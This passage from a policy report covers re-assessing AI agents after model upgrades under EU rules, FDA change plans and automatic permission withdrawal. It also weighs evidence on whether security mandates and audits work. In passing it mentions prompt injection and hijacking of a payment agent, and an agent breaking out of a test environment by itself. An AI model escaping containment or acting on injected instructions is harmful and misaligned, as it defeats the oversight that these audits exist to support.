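However, a company could pass its audit, switch models the next day and keep using the certificate for another 364 days. A validity period of 84 days would match the gap between the two Fable releases. But even the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe for frontier developers takes weeks to a few months, so its result could expire soon after the auditor delivered it. Short periods make more sense for checks that a program can repeat, such as trying to reach forbidden addresses from the agent's server.

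### Re-assessment after a substantial modification

The EU AI Act ties re-assessment to the change itself. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains how the Act defines a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system that is already on sale or in use:

1. If the provider foresaw or planned the change in the original conformity assessment, it isn't substantial.
2. Otherwise, it is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.
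3. A substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. If a customer made the change, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

The European Commission's text of Article 43 requires the new assessment even if the same customer keeps using the system. However, the EU's general guide to product rules does not require repeating tests of anything the change didn't affect. The Digital Omnibus, published on EUR-Lex, did not change the re-assessment rule.

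This definition is hard to apply to software that changes every few weeks. In one of Schnurr's examples, the vendor of a system that a retailer uses to screen job applications replaces the underlying model with a newer one, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. Whether this change is substantial depends partly on what the vendor anticipated in the original assessment. A vendor can therefore save itself later work by describing its planned changes broadly, and if it assesses itself, no outsider has to approve the description.

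The Act is also unclear about how likely a change must be to affect compliance. The definition covers changes that do affect it, but *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, covers any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. Nearly every model upgrade may affect compliance, so the difference could decide whether vendors re-assess their agents once a year or every few months. As of June 2026, the European Commission had not yet published its guidelines on the subject.

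Many small updates can also add up to a large change, so Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of them amounts to a substantial modification. He would weigh this check against its cost to companies, and he wants routine updates to stay outside the definition. His paper appeared in a series that had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which could benefit from a narrow definition.

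A change to one system can undermine the assessment of another. In Schnurr's hospital example, a vendor updates software that estimates how risky surgery is for each patient. The vendor had planned the update, so it probably doesn't count as substantial. But another vendor's alarm system alerts the ward based on those estimates, and it may now work less well even though nobody has altered it.

The definition has a more basic gap for security, because it covers only changes to the system. If somebody discovers a new way to hijack the invoice agent, that wouldn't trigger a re-assessment, because the agent hasn't changed. The provider might learn of the attack through the Act's separate duty to monitor systems after sale. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

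The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar definition, and the Commission's draft guidance on it is more useful for agents. Schnurr reports that the draft's factors include whether an update creates new routes of attack, or makes a known risk more likely or more damaging. By that test, adding web search to the invoice agent would probably count as a substantial modification unless the original risk assessment had allowed for it.

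Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates with a stricter trigger for renewal. A change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or working environment can invalidate them. To renew a certificate, the developer submits the updated agent and a new autonomy case, and the certifier repeats the original procedure. The repeat can be faster if the update is minor and the certifier approved an earlier version. The rule would cover upgrades that a vendor might prefer to call routine, but Feng and colleagues don't define "minor" or explain how the certifier would learn of a change that the developer didn't report.

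### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers of AI devices use their first application to seek approval for future changes to the device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that once the changes are approved, the manufacturer can make them without applying again. Otherwise, the manufacturer would have to prepare a new submission for each significant change, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*.

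Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that such a plan describes the changes, how they will be developed, tested and introduced, and their likely effect. The table gives two invented examples.

| Part of the plan | Software that finds fractures in X-rays | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain twice a year on X-rays from more hospitals | Move to a newer version of the same developer's model |
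| Method | Release a version only if it finds 95% of the fractures in 2,000 X-rays it has never seen | Release a version only if it withstands 3,000 attempts by five skilled testers |
| Effect | Check whether accuracy falls for any group of patients | Check whether the agent still pays genuine invoices correctly, and keep the old version ready |

With such a plan, the auditor approves a test instead of a particular model. The invoice agent's vendor could agree in June on what a model released in September must withstand, without yet knowing how that model will behave. The vendor could then upgrade as soon as the model passed the test.

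Testing would still be expensive. If five testers needed two weeks for each upgrade, four upgrades a year would take 40 person-weeks. A vendor could spread the cost over 1,000 customers, but a company that built an agent for itself might upgrade less often to avoid it. The vendor would run these tests without an auditor present, so the auditor should repeat some of them at the next visit.

The EU's rules leave room for a similar approach, because a change that the provider planned in the original assessment doesn't count as substantial. Article 43 makes this explicit for systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider has documented the changes in advance. But the FDA must authorise each plan, whereas most providers of high-risk AI in the EU would approve their own.

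### Withdrawing permission automatically

The fastest response is to have software cut an agent's permissions as soon as the evidence supporting them no longer applies. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes whether a test result is still genuine and current from whether it applies to the agent as it is now. An expiry date combines these two questions. For example, an audit of an agent in June may remain an accurate record for years but stop applying in September because the agent has changed.

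For the invoice agent, Shajari's method would work roughly like this:

1. The company sets the most that the agent may ever do.
2. Software stores the test results that justify the agent's permissions, each with the conditions under which it holds, such as the model version.
3. When a condition changes, the software works out which results no longer apply and cuts the permissions according to rules the company wrote beforehand.
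4. Each approved payment carries the version number of the permissions under which the software approved it. If the permissions change before the payment goes out, the payment software rejects it.
5. New test results can restore the permissions, but never beyond the company's maximum.

Shajari built a prototype around a trading agent and a simulated broker, and ran six kinds of test.

| What happened in the test | Result |
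|---|---|
| The agent ordered shares it was allowed to trade, then options and a product nobody had authorised | The software passed the share order and blocked the other two |
| Another model replaced the one the evidence covered | The agent's permissions shrank, by an amount that Shajari doesn't report |
| The market moved outside the conditions of earlier tests, then returned to normal | The order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading stopped, until the old conditions returned |
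| Two sets of rules used the same evidence | One allowed orders of up to $1,000 and no live trading, and the other allowed up to $5,000 and live trading |
| Somebody changed the colour theme of a dashboard | Nothing |
| The agent tried to use an approval from before its permissions shrank | The software rejected the order before it reached the broker |

In the market test, the agent lost permissions even though nobody had changed it, a case the EU's definition would miss. A company could also remove permissions when someone discovers a new attack. The dashboard test matters too, because operators would soon switch off a system that stopped their agent after every trivial change.

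These tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules would keep a real agent safe. Shajari fed each change directly into the software, so the tests didn't measure how quickly a company would notice a change. If the model's developer altered the model without changing its version number, the agent could keep all its permissions. The framework, the software and the tests also came from the same research effort, and Shajari hasn't compared the method with other well-built systems.

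Much of the paper is still a proposal. Shajari didn't test agents that learn while they work, nor did he test cutting an agent's permissions when it behaves suspiciously or gradually expanding them when it has a good record. The prototype also can't recall an order once it has gone to a real broker, and a company would have the same problem with a payment its bank has accepted. An attacker could also fake warning signs until the agent lost its permissions and the company's suppliers went unpaid.

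Khan and K S propose that operators decide when to demote a coding agent by replaying a fixed set of tasks, for example after a model upgrade, and comparing the results with predefined thresholds. They grade autonomy separately for each type of task, so an agent could lose the right to release software but still be allowed to edit it.

### Three changes to the invoice agent

Suppose that in September, three months after the audit, the vendor moves the invoice agent to a new model version. The company is also considering raising the limit from $5,000 to $50,000 per invoice, or giving the agent a second bank account with the same limits as the first. The table shows whether each change would trigger a re-assessment. This agent isn't high-risk, so the EU's rule wouldn't apply to it, but the EU row assumes that it is high-risk.

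| Rule | New model version | Limit of $50,000 | Second account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly expiry | No | No | No |
| Substantial modification (EU) | Unclear, unless the vendor planned for it | Probably, unless the vendor's assessment allowed for it | Possibly, and more likely if the account pays wages |
| Certificate renewal (Feng and colleagues) | Yes, perhaps a quick one | Unclear, since the autonomy level stays the same | Probably, because the agent's working environment changes |
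| Plan approved in advance, for model upgrades only | No, if the new version passes the agreed test | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic withdrawal (Shajari) | Yes, and the agent stops paying invoices alone until it passes new tests | Yes, and the limit stays at $5,000 until new tests support a higher one | Yes, and the agent can't use the account until then |

Yearly expiry gives the worst result for the payment limit. The agent could lose $50 million before the weekly check of the bank statement, if the account held that much, and no auditor would examine the agent until June. The EU's rule would probably apply to this change because employees would no longer approve invoices between $5,000 and $50,000, and Schnurr lists changes to human oversight among those that can alter a system's risk. The company would then become the provider and have to assess the agent itself, which it may not know how to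 do.

The last row assumes that the company has written suitable rules. Automatic withdrawal could also leave suppliers waiting for their money on the day of an upgrade. The vendor can avoid this by testing the new model in a copy of the system before switching.

A standard can set different rules for different changes. Raising a payment limit or adding an account should require a fresh assessment first, because these changes are rare and directly increase the possible loss. Model upgrades are too frequent for that, so a test approved in advance would suit them better. A yearly audit would still be necessary to catch new attacks, alterations to the system's memory and small changes that nobody reported.

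The company also has to know when the vendor changes something. Schnurr finds that the AI Act largely does not specify how companies along the supply chain should tell each other about modifications. A standard could require the vendor to give notice before every upgrade and the company to log the model version behind each payment. The auditor could then check the log against the list of versions that passed the agreed test. Any payment made by a version not on the list would be a failure.

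## Do mandatory security standards improve security?

Companies that meet security standards report fewer breaches than companies that don't. Careful companies are more likely to comply, so the standards may not be the cause. The best evidence on audits comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditing in India, in which auditors told the truth far more often once the factories they examined no longer chose or paid them.

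### Payment cards

Businesses that accept payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which has more than 200 requirements. The card networks impose it by contract and can fine the bank that handles a merchant's card payments if the merchant doesn't comply. The largest merchants normally undergo a yearly assessment, while most small ones assess themselves.

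Many of the best-known figures come from Verizon, which sells both PCI assessments and breach investigations. Using about 200 assessments from 2008 and 2009, it found that breached organisations were 50% less likely to be compliant than its ordinary clients, according to eWeek's *Verizon*. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) reports a later result that looks even stronger. In nearly 300 card breaches that the company investigated between 2010 and 2016, none of the breached organisations was fully compliant at the time. Among the organisations Verizon assessed, the share in full compliance rose from 11.1% in 2012 to 55.4% in 2016. If compliance had no connection with breaches, at least 30 or so of the 300 should have been compliant.

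But full compliance means meeting every requirement at once. A merchant with a 99% chance of meeting each of 200 independent requirements has only a 13% chance of meeting them all. An investigator who knows there was a breach will also look harder than a routine assessor, and will usually find a fault. The council that runs PCI DSS argues that a breached company cannot have been compliant. As Vijayan (2015) points out, this sounds circular, and a standard cannot be evaluated if no breach can count as evidence against it.

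In Verizon's 2010 study, 21% of the breached organisations subject to PCI DSS had passed their most recent annual assessment, Digital Transactions reported. Either the assessor missed something or the company let its security slip afterwards. Fewer than a third of companies were still compliant six months after passing, according to eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Does Not Mean Companies Are Secure From Breaches*.

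In a 2011 survey of 670 security practitioners, 64% of organisations that complied with PCI DSS reported no card breach in the previous two years, against 38% of those that didn't comply (eWeek, *PCI DSS-Compliant Companies Suffer Fewer Data Breaches*). But the respondents were describing their own employers, and a competent security team would probably make a company both more likely to comply and less likely to be breached, even if the standard itself had no effect. Compliance records aren't fully reliable either. A former PCI auditor told Digital Transactions that banks may report a merchant as compliant when it isn't, partly to avoid fines.

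### The power grid and hospitals

The North American power grid has a stricter regime. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards bind the companies that own or run important parts of the grid, and US regulators approved the first set in 2008. Auditors inspect the companies, and the maximum penalty exceeds $1 million a day for each violation. In 2019 the grid's standards body announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations.

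Such penalties show that auditors find violations, but not that correcting them keeps attackers out. That effect is hard to measure because successful cyberattacks on the grid are rare and the rules cover all the large operators, which leaves no obvious comparison group.

The early CIP standards are better evidence of how self-classification can fail. They protected only the assets that each company itself classed as critical. In 2009 the standards body complained that only 29% of power generation companies had identified even one critical asset. Later versions replaced much of this judgement with fixed criteria, such as a power station's output.

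US hospitals have had to follow a federal security rule for patients' electronic records since 2005. The health department can audit them but has done so sparingly. In 2024 its inspector general found that the department's audits had covered only eight of 180 requirements in its privacy, security and breach rules, and that none of the eight concerned technical safeguards.

One of the better comparisons in security comes from a related programme that paid hospitals to use electronic records if they declared that they met certain standards, including a security risk analysis. In a 2018 study, Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson matched these hospitals with similar ones that hadn't made the declaration. The declaring hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but the improvement didn't continue the next year. Accidental breaches by staff rose and later fell, and deliberate breaches by insiders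 weren't linked to the declaration. Matching can't account for differences that the researchers couldn't observe, such as the quality of management.

### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme with five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, malware protection and prompt software updates. For the basic certificate, a company completes a questionnaire that a certification body reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of its systems. The scheme is voluntary, but suppliers need a certificate for some central government contracts. In the survey for Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), 35% of organisations gave this as their main reason for first getting certified, more than gave any other reason.

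The Cyber Essentials controls stop many simple attacks. Tests by Such, Ciholas and colleagues covered attacks that need only ready-made tools. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) describes a 2015 test in which the controls dealt with 131 of 200 known vulnerabilities. Pye Tait Consulting cites 2015 research that put the figure at 99% for vulnerabilities that attackers exploit over the internet. The higher figure may also include vulnerabilities that the controls only partly blocked. Neither figure measures how many certified companies keep the controls working.

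The UK government relies more on insurance data. The NCSC, the country's national cyber security agency, says organisations with a certificate are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. In 2026 the government described this figure as "proving it works".

A lower rate of insurance claims among certified companies doesn't prove that certification improves security, because companies that seek certification probably differ from those that don't. Suppose careful companies make one claim a year per 1,000 companies and careless ones make ten. If 90% of certified companies are careful but only 20% of the others are, the certified group will make 77% fewer claims per company even if certification has no effect.

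The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* says the cover is for organisations with turnover below £20 million and pays at most £25,000, so the data may reveal little about large companies or expensive attacks. An earlier figure, of 80% fewer claims in 2022, comes from comparing certified organisations with uncertified ones that held the same policy. This makes the claims easier to compare, but the two groups could still differ in how careful they were.

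Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one, but couldn't establish whether the scheme improves security. It asked about understanding and confidence rather than measuring the effect on attacks, because an organisation may rarely suffer an attack and may not admit to one. Of the certificate holders, 91% said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected against common attacks. But organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own security, and the consultants think they were probably overconfident.

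A company that makes all its partners get certified provides a slightly better test, because the less careful partners get certified too. The NCSC cites a wealth manager that asked more than 2,800 partner firms to get certified and then saw about 80% fewer incidents. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the fall had other causes, such as staff training. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* may eventually give a clearer answer, because it follows the same organisations for several years and examines how their security practices relate to incidents.

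### Auditors who depend on their clients

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required industrial plants that could cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly report from an independent auditor. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably reported measurements they hadn't taken.

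Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it for two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
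| Repeat measurements | None that the auditors knew about | Unannounced visits to check 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems. It therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

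The trial can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group received all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. For example, an auditor could accept a higher fee and still misreport if nobody repeated the measurements. They also warn that the result may not apply in other industries or countries. Even so, Gujarat's three-year limit resembles the rotation rules that researchers have proposed for AI auditors, and it didn't keep auditors honest by itself.

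### What certifiers have missed

Security auditors have missed serious faults as well. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine, and an outside auditor had certified it against a European standard. In 2011 a hacker broke in and created more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Investigators found outdated software on the public web servers, no antivirus software on the servers they examined, and a weak password that gave access to all the servers that issued certificates. A few days of technical testing would probably have revealed all three faults.

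The EU has also had trouble with notified bodies, the outside assessors that its AI Act relies on. PIP, a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while a German notified body certified its quality system. The assessors announced their visits in advance, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

An organisation can also hold a management certificate and still have poor technical security. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organisations that were certified to ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls in Cyber Essentials. The sample is small, but these organisations had no obvious reason to understate their security.

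A more serious accusation came in March 2026, when an anonymous whistleblower alleged in *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) that Delve, a start-up that sells software for automating compliance, had fabricated evidence, written auditors' conclusions for them and sent customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper checks. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the allegations concern ISO 27001 and SOC 2, a type of report in which an auditor assesses a company's security controls.

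These claims remain unproven. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* notes that Delve disputes parts of them and that nobody can tell how common such practices are. If the claims are true, hundreds of companies may have received worthless reports, and their customers may have relied on them. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates could be liable.

Automation can improve an audit, because software that collects a company's real settings every hour provides better evidence than a screenshot an employee takes once a year. But if the same supplier produces the evidence, drafts the conclusion and chooses the auditor, there has been no independent check. A regulator could look for warning signs, such as many reports with identical wording or dozens of companies all claiming no incidents.

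### Do checklists and old rules make security worse?

Critics of mandates argue that companies spend their security budget on passing the audit instead of on stopping attackers. The PCI figures partly support them, since most companies that passed had fallen out of compliance within six months. So does 2014 research by Kwon and Johnson, who found that security spending by US healthcare organisations was associated with a smaller improvement when regulators pushed for it than when it was voluntary.

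By contrast, about 76% of Cyber Essentials users told Pye Tait Consulting that they had taken further precautions beyond the scheme's five controls. But many of these organisations chose to join, so they may already have cared more about security than most. Overall, the evidence suggests that companies neglect what they don't expect to be checked, though it doesn't show that checklists usually make security worse. Unannounced tests should therefore work better than scheduled yearly ones.

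Another common objection is that written rules go out of date, as password rules did. In 2017 NIST advised organisations to stop making people change their passwords at regular intervals, because people tend to choose weaker ones when forced to change. PCI DSS still required a change every 90 days until a revision in 2022 added alternatives, so for almost five years a merchant that followed NIST's advice could fail its assessment.

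But a standard can change faster than that. The bodies behind Cyber Essentials review its technical controls every 12 months, and most of the controls last because they are basic. An attacker can still exploit a missing update in 2026, just as in 2014. Legislators can therefore put stable duties in the law, such as limiting access and keeping records, and let a regulator revise the list of attacks that testers must try.

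### Who writes the rules and who pays?

Large companies can send experts to every drafting meeting, so they may shape a standard to suit themselves. The power grid's experience partly supports this objection. The industry drafts and votes on the CIP standards, and the federal regulator can reject a standard or order changes but doesn't write its own. The first version let companies decide which of their assets it covered. The regulator and the standards body eventually got fixed criteria adopted, but the version that grades systems as high, medium or low impact took effect only in 2016. Companies with useful technical knowledge should help write a standard for agents, but they shouldn't control its scope.

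Companies that capture a standard can also use it to shift costs onto others. The large card networks set up the council that runs PCI DSS, while merchants and their banks bear most of the cost of compliance. This isn't necessarily unfair, since merchants hold the data that thieves want, but the card networks have less reason than a neutral regulator to ask whether each requirement is worth its cost.

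Small companies have the strongest case against expensive mandates. About 30.8% of the UK's large private businesses hold the relatively cheap Cyber Essentials certificate, compared with only 3.8% of those with 10 to 49 employees and 0.2% of those with fewer than ten. Cost may not be the main reason, because many of the smallest businesses have no government customers and little IT. But The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported in 2024 that more than 99% of eligible organisations ignored the scheme, so it can't protect most of the country by itself.

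Official estimates of compliance costs for AI vary widely. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance for a typical €170,000 high-risk system would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's price in total. A business using the system would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

These figures are far below the €216,000 to €319,000 that studies for the Commission estimated for a company with 50 employees. The difference comes mostly from the cost of setting up a quality management system, which a larger company may already have. If the small company had revenue of €5 million, it would spend 4% to 6% of that in the first year. A company with 100 times the revenue could spend ten times as much, and that would be only about 0.5% of its revenue. All these estimates predate the final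 text of the Act and the widespread use of agents by companies, so they are a rough guide at best.

Risk classes and shared vendor audits can reduce this burden. But legislators shouldn't exempt a company merely because it is small, since a ten-person company's agent can attack a hospital as easily as a bank's agent can.

Open-source developers often have no revenue, and a volunteer who publishes free code can't afford an audit. EU law makes some allowance for this. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but not high-risk ones, and the Cyber Resilience Act exempts developers who don't supply their software commercially. A company that builds a product with their code is then responsible for the product's security. The same division of responsibility would suit agents, because the company that operates an agent decides what it can access. It would work less well for a very capable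 model with published weights, since anyone could remove the safeguards and the developer couldn't withdraw the copies.

### What carries over to AI agents

The lesson from Gujarat is the most applicable to AI, because AI auditors face similar incentives. Pollution is also more like a control incident than card theft is, because both mainly harm outsiders. A regulator could assign and pay the auditors, and have a second team repeat a random fifth of their tests.

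Repeating a test on an agent is harder than measuring pollution again. In Gujarat the second team typically arrived ten days after the first, and within ten days an agent may be running on a different model. The auditor would therefore have to preserve the exact version and settings. Chance also affects tests of agents more. If the auditor reported no failures in 300 trials and the second team found three in another 300, the regulator couldn't conclude that the auditor had lied, because an agent that fails 0.5% of the time could easily produce both results. The regulator would need more trials, or the recordings of the original ones.

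The case for basic controls also applies to AI agents, because unneeded access and unpatched software help an attacker who targets an agent just as they help one who targets a laptop. But installing updates quickly works because somebody has already written the fix, and nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. The results for Cyber Essentials and PCI DSS are therefore weak evidence about how well a mandate would stop prompt injection. They are even weaker evidence about how well it would stop an agent from breaking out of a test environment by itself, because both schemes protect an organisation from attackers and don't examine what its own software might do to others.

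Lawmakers could get better evidence by introducing a mandate in stages. There are too few frontier developers for a useful trial, but many thousands of businesses use agents. Suppose a regulator chose 5,000 of them and required a random half to comply a year before the rest. If 4% of businesses would normally have a serious incident in that year and the rule halved the risk, the regulator could expect incidents at about 100 of the businesses that had not yet had to comply and 50 of those that had, a difference that chance would rarely produce. With only 1,000 businesses, the expected numbers would be 20 and 10, which would be much less convincing.

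Both groups would have to report their incidents, but the group under the mandate might notice more of them because it kept better logs, which could make the rule appear to worsen security. To avoid this, the regulator could send the same harmless test attacks to agents in both groups and count how many succeed, much as the researchers in Gujarat measured pollution themselves.
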